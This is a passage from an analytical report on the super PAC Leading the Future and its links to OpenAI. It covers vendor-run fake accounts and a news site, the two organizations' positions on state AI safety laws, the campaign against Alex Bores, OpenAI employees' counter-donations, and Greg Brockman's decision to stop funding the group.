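Johnston is a critic of OpenAI, and he says an anonymous account linked to the network had attacked him personally. His stake in the dispute matters less because the network confirmed that its vendors were involved in both cases he investigated.

LTF's claim of ignorance about the news site could be true. Campaign groups hire consultants who hire others, and a client may never learn how a small firm got a story published. But Hunt said that Moffatt and Vlasto make every decision about operations. If they do, they are responsible for the vendors they choose, the instructions they give and the checks they fail to make, even if they didn't know what their contractors were doing. The network can't easily claim ignorance about the influencers, because the agency said it reported to Vlasto.

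Leamer is responsible too, as head of the nonprofit that hired SM4 and the vendor behind the X accounts. The donors' responsibility depends mainly on what they knew and when.

### What OpenAI knew

No published evidence shows that OpenAI, Lehane or Brockman knew about any of these three operations before reporters exposed them. Johnston wrote that the company appeared to be funding the news site, but he was treating LTF's money as OpenAI's. He also suggested that the site might have used OpenAI's models, but he had no evidence of which models it used.

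One allegation involves an OpenAI executive. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that Vlasto and Jason Kwon helped amplify content from the anonymous accounts, including memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. It calls Kwon OpenAI's chief operating officer, although he is its chief strategy officer, and does not say which posts he shared.

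If Kwon did share some of this content, he presumably liked it, but sharing it wouldn't show that he knew about the link to Build American AI. People often share posts from anonymous accounts without knowing who runs them. The allegation against Vlasto is more serious because he helps to lead the network whose vendor ran the accounts. He would have had both the means and the duty to find out where the posts came from.

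Lehane's history doesn't supply the missing evidence either. In a talk at Amherst College that Lapowsky quotes, he argued that political opponents should pay "some type of price", at least by having their backers and motives exposed. That is aggressive, but exposing backers is close to the opposite of inventing anonymous people to speak for a hidden sponsor. Fairshake's best-known tactic was to advertise under its own name. Someone who helped copy Fairshake could have expected harsh attacks on candidates without expecting fake activists and reporters.

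Once the stories appeared, OpenAI's leaders could no longer say they didn't know. OpenAI distanced itself from the news site, and Lehane told reporters he disliked some of what LTF was doing. In a June 1 post, the company criticized astroturfing but did not accuse LTF of it. There is still no public sign that Lehane or Brockman privately asked LTF to stop. The Brockmans made their only gifts to the group at least seven months before reporters exposed any of the three operations.

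## Whether Leading the Future speaks for OpenAI in Washington

OpenAI says that no outside political group speaks for it. Comparing what LTF and OpenAI have asked legislators for is one way to test this, though agreement alone would prove little. Both favored national rules over state ones in 2025. Their positions differed for a few weeks in May 2026, when OpenAI endorsed a strict state safety law, but by mid-June LTF's network had moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

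### Where each organization stood

In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, but every senator except Thom Tillis voted to remove it, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*. The industry then had to deal with the states one at a time.

In August 2025, the month LTF launched, Lehane wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he asked the state to let developers meet its requirements by following federal or international ones. California was then considering SB 53, a safety and transparency bill for the most advanced models. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the critic nomadsvagabonds called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage" aimed at the core of that bill. Newsom signed SB 53 in September.

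OpenAI's position changed most visibly in Illinois. In April 2026 it supported SB 3444, which would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. The bill required a public safety plan, but experts told Fortune (2026) that it set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* notes that the bill would have lapsed if Congress passed an overlapping law.

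OpenAI dropped its support after employees objected. On May 13 it endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, in *Intelligence as a Utility*, an issue of its policy newsletter. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year, report on their models before releasing them, and undergo annual independent audits.

| Policy | OpenAI | LTF and Build American AI | Andreessen Horowitz |
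| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal preemption | June 3, 2026: supports it for frontier safety laws, once a comprehensive federal framework exists | 2025: ran a $10 million campaign for it. June 2026: still wants a national framework | Has long opposed state AI laws |
| California SB 53 | August 2025: sought another way to comply. June 3, 2026: supports it as a model | No known position | No known position beyond its general opposition to state laws |
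| New York RAISE Act | June 3, 2026: supports it as a model | November 2025: opposed. By June 12, 2026: endorsed | A group it backs opposed it |
| Illinois SB 3444 (liability) | April 2026: supported. May 2026: dropped | No known position | No known position |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits) | May 13, 2026: endorsed | Build American AI endorsed it after it passed on May 27 | A group it backs opposed it |

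OpenAI's June positions come from the policy agenda it published two days after its statement about LTF (OpenAI, 2026). The evidence for the other two columns is thinner. Transformer is the only source for LTF's endorsement of the RAISE Act. Andreessen Horowitz declined to comment to Transformer, so we can only guess its stance on the New York and Illinois laws from that of the American Innovators Network, a group it backs.

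OpenAI's support for state laws also conflicts less with LTF's main goal than it may appear to. Lehane calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass matching laws which Congress can then turn into a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane warned states against adding their own requirements and called a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward". That draft would block certain state AI rules for three years, and 203 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose this, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

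OpenAI and LTF therefore both want federal rules to replace state ones eventually, though they disagreed about what states should do in the meantime. OpenAI, LTF and Andreessen Horowitz have all warned of a "patchwork" of state laws, so a congressional aide would not be able to tell from the wording alone which of them was making the argument.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act and wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required large AI developers to follow safety plans and disclose critical incidents, with penalties of up to $30 million. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that Bores also thought a federal law would be best, but said "the optimal version is one that exists".

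In November 2025, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, LTF named Bores as its first target in the midterms. It called his bill ideological and harmful to American competitiveness, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. Its ads against him began in December. That same week, Hochul replaced the bill's text with language almost identical to California's SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. The law LTF later endorsed was therefore quite different from the bill it first attacked.

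LTF spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Published totals for spending in his favor vary because they cover different groups. The Verge Today gives $19.4 million for all the technology-funded super PACs that supported him, including one connected to the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen. Sledge counts only the LTF and Public First networks, which together spent $21.3 million on the race. Subtracting LTF's share leaves about $13 million for Public First, so the Larsen-linked group probably accounts for most of the other $6 million in The Verge Today's total.

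Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, on June 23, 2026. Lasher won 39% of the vote, roughly four points more than Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of LTF's first victories in a competitive race.

It is hard to say how much LTF contributed to that victory. Lasher was the favorite and the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Bores's supporters outspent LTF by more than two to one. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that LTF's attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began. Calvin opposes LTF, and Bores may have risen in the polls for other reasons, but other reporting also credits the attacks with making him nationally known.

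LTF gained little on policy either way, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supports a moratorium on building data centers. The spending makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described it that way to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

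By the time New York voted, LTF had already endorsed Bores's law, the RAISE Act. If LTF had objected mainly to the act, it would have had little reason to keep opposing its sponsor. LTF may have disliked what Bores would do in Congress, or decided that abandoning its first target would make later threats less believable.

### The shift in May and June 2026

The order of events matters here, because LTF's critics could read it as a sign that the group takes its policy from OpenAI.

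- **May 13:** OpenAI endorses SB 315.
- **May 27:** The Illinois House gives the bill final passage, according to Perlo (2026) of NBC News.
- **Between May 27 and June 12:** Build American AI endorses SB 315, and LTF endorses the RAISE Act.
- **June 3:** OpenAI names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as models for other states.
- **June 4:** Obernolte and Trahan release their draft federal bill.
- **June 23:** Bores loses his primary.
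- **By July 6:** Governor JB Pritzker has signed SB 315, as Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reported.

LTF endorsed the RAISE Act before Bores's defeat, so the defeat can't have caused the endorsement. Build American AI's support for SB 315 came too late to help the bill through the legislature, though it might have made a veto slightly less likely. OpenAI did not follow the network on SB 315, at least in public.

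The endorsements can't show that OpenAI caused the shift. Both organizations were responding to the same bills, polls and activity in Congress, and one may have moved faster. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 315 before it passed, so the network was following much of the industry as well as OpenAI. There are only two endorsements, and nobody has published a message or described a meeting that connects them to OpenAI.

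The best evidence that OpenAI influences LTF is that LTF's network went against Andreessen Horowitz, or at least against a group the firm backs. That group, the American Innovators Network, opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315. If LTF simply followed Andreessen Horowitz, its largest donor, it should have opposed the bills too, or kept quiet. Transformer describes LTF's network as under pressure to please two backers whose views were diverging. The Brockmans' second $25 million was also overdue at the time, which gave LTF a reason to avoid contradicting OpenAI.

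This could have happened without private contact, if Moffatt and Vlasto read OpenAI's newsletter and decided it would be awkward to attack a law their donor's company had endorsed. The evidence for influence would be weaker if the American Innovators Network had opposed the RAISE Act only before Hochul rewrote it.

Public opinion gave LTF a reason to support a couple of safety laws, but it doesn't explain why LTF acted in June. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Supporting the laws was an easy way to answer the charge that LTF opposed all regulation, especially with the primary approaching. But AI had been unpopular for months, and it ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters, according to polling by Blue Rose Research that Rogelberg cites.

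Public opinion better explains LTF's behavior after the primary. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers and automation.

LTF may have decided for its own reasons that these laws were no longer worth fighting. New York had already enacted the RAISE Act, and SB 315 had passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that much of New York's final law was copied directly from California's, and that because the two matched, developers had so far avoided the extra compliance burden that preemption supporters had predicted.

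Endorsing such laws could even help LTF get the national law it wanted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the modest state laws that passed mirror what companies already do and could serve as a model for a federal law that overrides other state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft made that a real possibility. The timing also weakens this explanation, because Hochul had rewritten the RAISE Act six months before LTF endorsed it.

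The most likely explanation combines the first and last of these. LTF could accept the laws without giving up much, and OpenAI's public support gave it a reason to do so then. This is a guess based mostly on timing, and it could be true even if no one at OpenAI contacted LTF. LTF also changed its spending much less than its messaging. Transformer noted that the network was still funding candidates who opposed strict regulation.

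### Roon's objection and Andreessen Horowitz

In the post Obsolete quoted, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee Roon objected to equating LTF with Global Affairs. Roon wrote that the two hold "entirely opposite views" but did not say on which issues.

The RAISE Act is the clearest candidate for a disagreement between OpenAI and LTF. LTF spent months attacking the act and its sponsor, while OpenAI came to treat it as a model for other states. SB 315 is a weaker example because Build American AI supported it within weeks of OpenAI, and there is no record of the LTF network opposing it before then. On preemption, "entirely opposite" exaggerates the difference, which is mainly that OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal framework first.

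Much of what LTF has said matches the positions of Andreessen Horowitz, its largest donor and a longtime opponent of state AI laws, at least as well as it matches OpenAI's. If LTF spoke for anyone in 2025, the case is stronger that it spoke for the firm than for OpenAI.

OpenAI's interests also differ from those of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many start-ups. OpenAI is a large developer that can afford audits and safety reports. When it publicly promoted SB 53 in August 2026, one expert told Fortune (2026) that the law might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. If so, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to support laws that an investor in start-ups dislikes. However, SB 315's main duties fall on large developers, so the burden on start-ups may be small.

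Roon's objection is good evidence that LTF doesn't simply repeat OpenAI's positions, but it doesn't settle whether the group serves the company. A company can endorse moderate laws in its own name and still benefit when someone else punishes legislators who write stricter ones. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned this, but policy differences alone don't rule it out.

### What congressional offices believe

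Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, replied to Roon that people in Washington see Leading the Future as "the real voice of OpenAI". He said that everyone working on AI policy there routinely hears congressional offices say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what the super PAC wants. He said this was because OpenAI's top executives fund the group.

No congressional staff member appears to have said on the record that they take Leading the Future to speak for OpenAI. Some of the best evidence that staff do comes from Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who welcomed the June 1 statement as something to show congressional staff. That would be an odd reason to welcome it if staff already understood the difference between OpenAI and the super PAC, though Jain didn't describe any particular conversation.

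Lasher's victory speech is the nearest thing to direct testimony from a politician. He addressed "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race and said he wouldn't take his cues from either. Rogelberg identified them as Anthropic and OpenAI. Lasher was a state legislator speaking to supporters, so the speech shows how a future member of Congress chose to talk about the money, but not necessarily what he knew about its source.

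Reporters often make the same connection:

- City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) listed "Open AI" among the winners of the primary.
- Rogelberg wrote that the two companies had spent $27 million on the race.
- Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described super PACs "backed by OpenAI", although the article's summary correctly named Brockman as the donor.
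- WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* attributed the advertising about Bores to "AI companies".

Taken literally, the $27 million figure is wrong about both companies, because nobody has traced OpenAI money to LTF and Anthropic had barred Public First from spending Anthropic's gift on elections. Other outlets were more careful. NOTUS named Brockman among LTF's donors, and the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* called LTF a group backed by venture capitalists, without mentioning OpenAI.

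This coverage makes Kasten's account more believable but doesn't independently confirm it. Congressional staff read the news, so they may have picked up the belief he described partly from reporters' shorthand. Some offices may also have come to believe it because of other executives' donations. Massoglia reports that in 2025 Altman gave the legal maximum to Tillis, the one senator who did not vote to remove the moratorium, and to Brett Guthrie, a House committee chair who supported the moratorium.

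Some of what Kasten heard may also have been accurate. An office that said "OpenAI wants preemption" would have been broadly right, since OpenAI's agenda supports it under certain conditions. The confusion matters most where the two organizations differ, for instance if an aide assumed that OpenAI wanted Bores defeated just because LTF did. Kasten gave no examples, so it is impossible to tell how often offices made that kind of mistake.

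### Why the belief matters even if it is wrong

A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill has to guess who might spend money against her. If she thinks LTF acts for OpenAI, she may treat a meeting with the company's lobbyists as a meeting with people who could fund her opponent. She might then soften the bill even though no one threatened her. OpenAI would have gained some influence from LTF's spending, even if it never asked for or wanted that spending.

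The New Republic reported fears that the campaign against Bores would affect other politicians in this way. So far, some evidence points against a broad effect. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had openly criticized AI super PAC money, won a state Senate seat the day Bores lost. He promised to keep working on AI policy. The 203 state legislators who opposed the federal draft had signed their letter a week earlier. But these are only the politicians who spoke up, and any who quietly dropped a bill would be much harder to find.

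The same belief can also hurt OpenAI. An aide who thinks LTF represents the company's real position has reason to discount what Global Affairs says, including its support for SB 315 and for federal testing of advanced models. If OpenAI is sincere about those policies, LTF makes it harder to win support for them. Lasher's speech suggests that politicians can also win applause by promising to ignore the company.

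OpenAI can try to correct the belief that LTF speaks for it, but a general denial is easy to make, even for a company that secretly approves of LTF. Openly criticizing the attacks on Bores would have been more convincing. OpenAI named his law as a model 20 days before the primary, in an agenda that mentioned neither Bores nor the group spending millions to defeat him. The omission may have been innocent, since the company says it stays out of elections. But a congressional office trying to work out what OpenAI wanted could easily have misread the silence.

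## What OpenAI's employees did, and why Brockman stopped giving

Some OpenAI employees had the same doubts about Leading the Future as people in Washington. They questioned the company's leaders about the group for months, and a few gave money to its opponents. In June 2026, Brockman told employees he and his wife had no plans to pay the second $25 million they had pledged.

### From the first complaints to Brockman's message

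Employees had complained about Brockman's political giving by February 2026, when Lehane told them in a memo that OpenAI would not fund super PACs itself. An employee told Transformer that staff raised concerns about LTF with Global Affairs in the spring and also objected to some of the company's own policy work. In May they pressed Lehane about LTF at a tense meeting.

On June 1, Jason Kwon gave staff a preview of the post in which OpenAI declared itself separate from LTF. Employees kept arguing about the group on the company's Slack for ten days. LTF became harder to defend within days of the post, when Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

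Brockman wrote to the staff on June 11. In the passage Yildirim quotes, he said he felt "terrible" that LTF "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction for people there, and that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He wrote that he and Anna had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

He did not announce this outside OpenAI, and few others knew for more than three months. In mid-July, WIRED and Fearn still described the couple's commitment as $50 million. The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on September 30, and the Wall Street Journal also published a story. According to Stan, the Brockmans' representative and LTF declined to comment to the Times.

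On October 2, Semafor published a longer account based on internal Slack messages, under a headline saying that employees had "forced" Brockman to back down. The reporter was Lovely, who also writes Obsolete and had argued there three weeks earlier that researchers have a lot of leverage over OpenAI, so the article shouldn't count as independent support for that argument. The messages are better evidence than the headline's "forced," which is a judgment about why Brockman acted. They show what people wrote and when, and the Times had also obtained the most important one.

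### Employees' gifts to the other side

Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that tech workers and labor unions launched in June 2026 to counter the industry's election spending. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it as a $5 million group. Like LTF, it had received much less than advertised, about $742,000 by June 30, according to Fearn.

In July, WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given Guardrails more than $215,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked at OpenAI since 2022 on ways to limit AI's harm to society, gave $200,000 of that. Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, who all work on safety or alignment, gave $5,000 each. Guardrails did not name the other three.

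Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Alex Bores, whom LTF was spending millions to defeat. He also gave directly to Bores and to two other candidates for Congress, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Wiener wrote SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI's leaders had opposed.

Other employees supported the same candidates. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) analyzed federal filings. They counted 16 OpenAI employees who gave $86,000 to Bores and 17 who gave $93,000 to Wiener. Fearn's figures, which also include Rutinel, total about $220,000 for the three campaigns.

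| Recipient | From OpenAI employees | Known donors | Cerón Uribe's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails Alliance | Over $215,000 | 7 | $200,000 |
| Dream NYC | $200,000 | 1 | $200,000 |
| Bores, Wiener and Rutinel campaigns | About $220,000 | At least 17 | $28,000 |
| **Total** | **About $635,000** | | **$428,000** |

One man gave about two-thirds of the money. The others gave a little over $200,000, nearly all of it to candidates. The total is about 2.5% of what the Brockmans gave LTF.

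The number of donors is also small. Between 17 and 33 employees gave to Bores or Wiener, depending on how many gave to both. By comparison, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for government help in slowing automated AI development, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The donor count is a poor guide to how many employees disliked LTF, because people may hold back from political donations for many reasons, including the cost and the FEC's publication of donors' names and employers.

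Anthropic's staff gave far more, mostly through a few very large gifts. Mission Local found that five of them gave $2.2 million to Public First and another gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. In direct gifts to candidates, the difference was the number of donors. For example, 45 Anthropic employees gave Bores $254,000, an average of between $5,000 and $6,000, about the same as the OpenAI donors. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees had made 302 gifts worth more than $880,000 by the end of March. Based on its average per donor, about 70 people gave.

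LTF's reports list no OpenAI employee except Brockman. This is weak evidence about staff opinion, because LTF raised its money from a handful of very rich donors and had little need for $5,000 checks. The company's leaders and staff also sometimes supported the same people. Altman gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who introduced an AI security bill this year, and employees gave Warner another $18,000.

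At least five of Guardrails' seven donors were missing from its filing for the period up to June 30, so they probably gave in July, some weeks after Brockman had told staff he was stopping his donations. If so, his message did not satisfy them. LTF still had the first $25 million and was spending it.

### Whether employees believed the company

Obsolete claims that OpenAI's employees were nearly the only people who believed in the separation, which implies that a good many of them did believe in it. The donations are weaker evidence against that than they seem, because an employee can oppose LTF without thinking that OpenAI controls it.

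Wolfe is the clearest example. When he welcomed the June 1 statement, he added that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about LTF. He then gave money to LTF's rival. These positions are consistent, because if LTF really is Brockman's private project, an employee who dislikes it can respond with a private donation of his own.

Cerón Uribe's explanation also fits OpenAI's account, because he blamed LTF on its donors and did not mention OpenAI as one of them. He told WIRED that "tech billionaires, such as Greg Brockman" had funded LTF to keep AI unregulated, and that his years of safety research would be wasted without rules to hold companies accountable.

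Other employees disputed the separation. According to Stan's summary of the Journal's story, some criticized Brockman's gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation. That criticism implies that Brockman was acting with or for the people who run OpenAI, regardless of whose money he gave. The employees who asked for a clarification at the May meeting may have suspected the company of lying, or may just have wanted an answer to give to friends.

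Fearn concluded that OpenAI's researchers "are treating his political spending as an OpenAI problem". That is true in the sense that the gift was causing trouble for the company, as Brockman said in his message. But an employee could agree with that and still accept that OpenAI had neither paid LTF nor given it orders.

The named employees tend to side with the company. Wolfe and Shantanu Jain welcomed the statement, and Roon and Joshua Achiam had each defended some version of the distinction. The critics in the Journal's story are anonymous. This pattern would be likely whatever most employees thought, because it is easier to agree with an employer in public than to accuse it of misleading people. So the public record probably overstates how widely the staff believe the company's claim, though nobody has surveyed them.

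Obsolete was therefore right that some employees accepted the company's account, but there is no good evidence that employees in general did. Near the end of his post, Lovely narrowed the claim, writing that "at least some of them" did not know better. He also left out the donations, which WIRED had reported almost two months earlier. The donations count against his theory that the separation worked by keeping employees from feeling responsible for LTF, because the statement reassured Wolfe and he still thought LTF was worth paying to oppose.

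### Why Brockman stopped

Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led to Brockman's reversal. The timing gives this some support. Employees argued about LTF for ten days before Brockman wrote to them, apologized for the distraction and said he had no plans to give more.

The competing explanation is that Brockman had his own concerns, especially about the campaign against Bores. According to the Journal, he said in a May interview, before the Slack argument, that he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions. Stan's summary doesn't name the decisions. The Bores campaign is the most likely example, because it was LTF's largest and most criticized, but that is a guess.

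Pho and Waldron wrote, by contrast, that Brockman "really didn't want" Bores to win. They seem to have inferred this from LTF's spending, which can't show what he wanted. LTF says its two consultants choose its targets, and its filings would list a donor who disliked a choice the same way as one who had asked for it.

The second $25 million was already overdue at the end of March, before the May meeting, the Slack argument and the first reports about the network's fake news site and paid influencers. The June argument therefore can't explain the delay, though the February complaints might. Either Brockman was already hesitating or the payment was simply late.

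Some of the pressure that people now cite came after Brockman's June message. Guardrails Alliance launched about a week after it, so the group's employee donors can't have persuaded him. Yildirim attributes his retreat to "intense backlash" and mentions an open letter in which more than 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged their party to refuse LTF's money, but they published it in September. Such events may explain why he did not change his mind again over the summer, but they can't explain the message. The ChatGPT boycott started before it and is a more likely source of outside pressure.

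The two explanations also overlap. Many of the employees who disliked LTF did so because of the Bores campaign, and Brockman may have come to share their view by listening to them. He could equally have had doubts from the start and taken the argument on Slack as a reason to act on them.

Staff pressure very probably explains why Brockman told employees about his plans on June 11, and why he chose the words he did. Whether it also explains why he never paid is less certain. Judging by the dates, he probably hesitated first, and the payment was already overdue when the argument on Slack led him to say he did not intend to give.

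### A donor's decision or a president's

OpenAI says Brockman made the gift on his own behalf, and his decision to stop giving can be read the same way. The money belonged to him and his wife, so he needed nobody's permission to keep it. The "we" in his message refers to the two of them. No published account describes Altman or the board telling him to stop, and the couple's own representative declined to comment to the Times.

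The reason Brockman gave for stopping suggests that his donations were not separate from OpenAI. He wrote to staff on the company's messaging service about the harm to OpenAI and the distraction for its employees, which a company president is expected to worry about. He did not say that LTF had backed the wrong candidates or that he had changed his mind about regulation. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had called political giving by its staff a separate activity. If he stopped giving partly because it was harming OpenAI, he could also have started because he expected it to help the company, and he had already linked his donations to OpenAI's mission.

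Still, people often drop a private activity because it is causing trouble at work, and that doesn't make it their employer's activity. The message is good evidence that Brockman saw his political giving and his job as connected, but not that OpenAI decided he should give or stop giving.

Brockman's remark about turning the ship may matter more, but it is ambiguous. He may have meant that he was looking for a way to change LTF's course, which would imply that he thought he had some influence over it. Or he may have been talking about the damage to OpenAI's reputation and morale. LTF endorsed the RAISE Act at about this time, which fits the first meaning. But it kept opposing the law's author until the June 23 primary, so if Brockman asked it to stop, he did not succeed.

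His silence outside the company is also hard to interpret. A public announcement in June would have done more than a Slack message to distance OpenAI from LTF. Candidates would also have learned from it that LTF had $25 million less to spend than they thought. Brockman may have wanted to spare the group that embarrassment, or to leave himself free to give later, as the words "at this time" allowed. Or he may have felt that he owed an explanation only to his colleagues.

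Brockman was still associated with LTF after he stopped giving. Three weeks after the Times story, Reuters published *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). The headline used the present tense, although the article said that he had "helped fund" the group. Brockman had by then signed, on OpenAI's behalf, President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement, which commits companies to work with independent auditors. Rozen reported this alongside LTF's spending on candidates who oppose restrictions on AI.

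### How much leverage researchers have

Like Lovely, Zhao Li of New York University thinks scarcity gives researchers power over OpenAI. Li, who studies the political activities of companies in new industries, told Mission Local that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic "command quite a bit of power in the labor market" because their talent is hard to replace.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's employees can leave if they want to. A study by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported in Fortune (2025), found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. OpenAI had kept 67% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic. These figures are more than a year old, and they don't show why people left. But Anthropic funds the other side in the fight over AI regulation, which made it an obvious choice for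 an employee upset about LTF.

The best-known case of employee leverage at OpenAI came in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis, after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. The episode shows how much power employees can have when they act together and have other jobs to go to. It is an imperfect precedent for the LTF dispute in 2026, when some employees opposed the company's president rather than fighting to bring back its chief executive.

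Employees got several things they wanted in 2026. OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill after they objected, and it published a statement about LTF after they asked for one, and then Brockman stopped giving. Any one of these could have another explanation; the bill, for instance, was unlikely to pass and was attracting bad publicity. But together they make it hard to believe that staff opinion had no effect. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) also described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies.

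The concessions were limited. OpenAI's statement condemned astroturfing without accusing LTF of it, and Brockman did not publicly criticize the group. He also kept his standing at the company. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that he was becoming more involved at every level of the company, as several other senior executives left before an expected stock market listing. Employees seem to have been able to make LTF a problem for him, but not to make him disown it.

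Lovely's other example, OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face attack, is weaker. The victim was another company, which could have revealed the attack itself, so OpenAI had a strong reason to disclose it even if its staff hadn't cared.

Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, saw the donations as a sign that OpenAI's employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose" their leaders. Li also presumed that the donors had job security. But individual researchers may not be safe, even if they are powerful as a group. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information. The three say they followed the company's norms and were punished for being outspoken about safety. Neither side has connected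 the dismissals to LTF.
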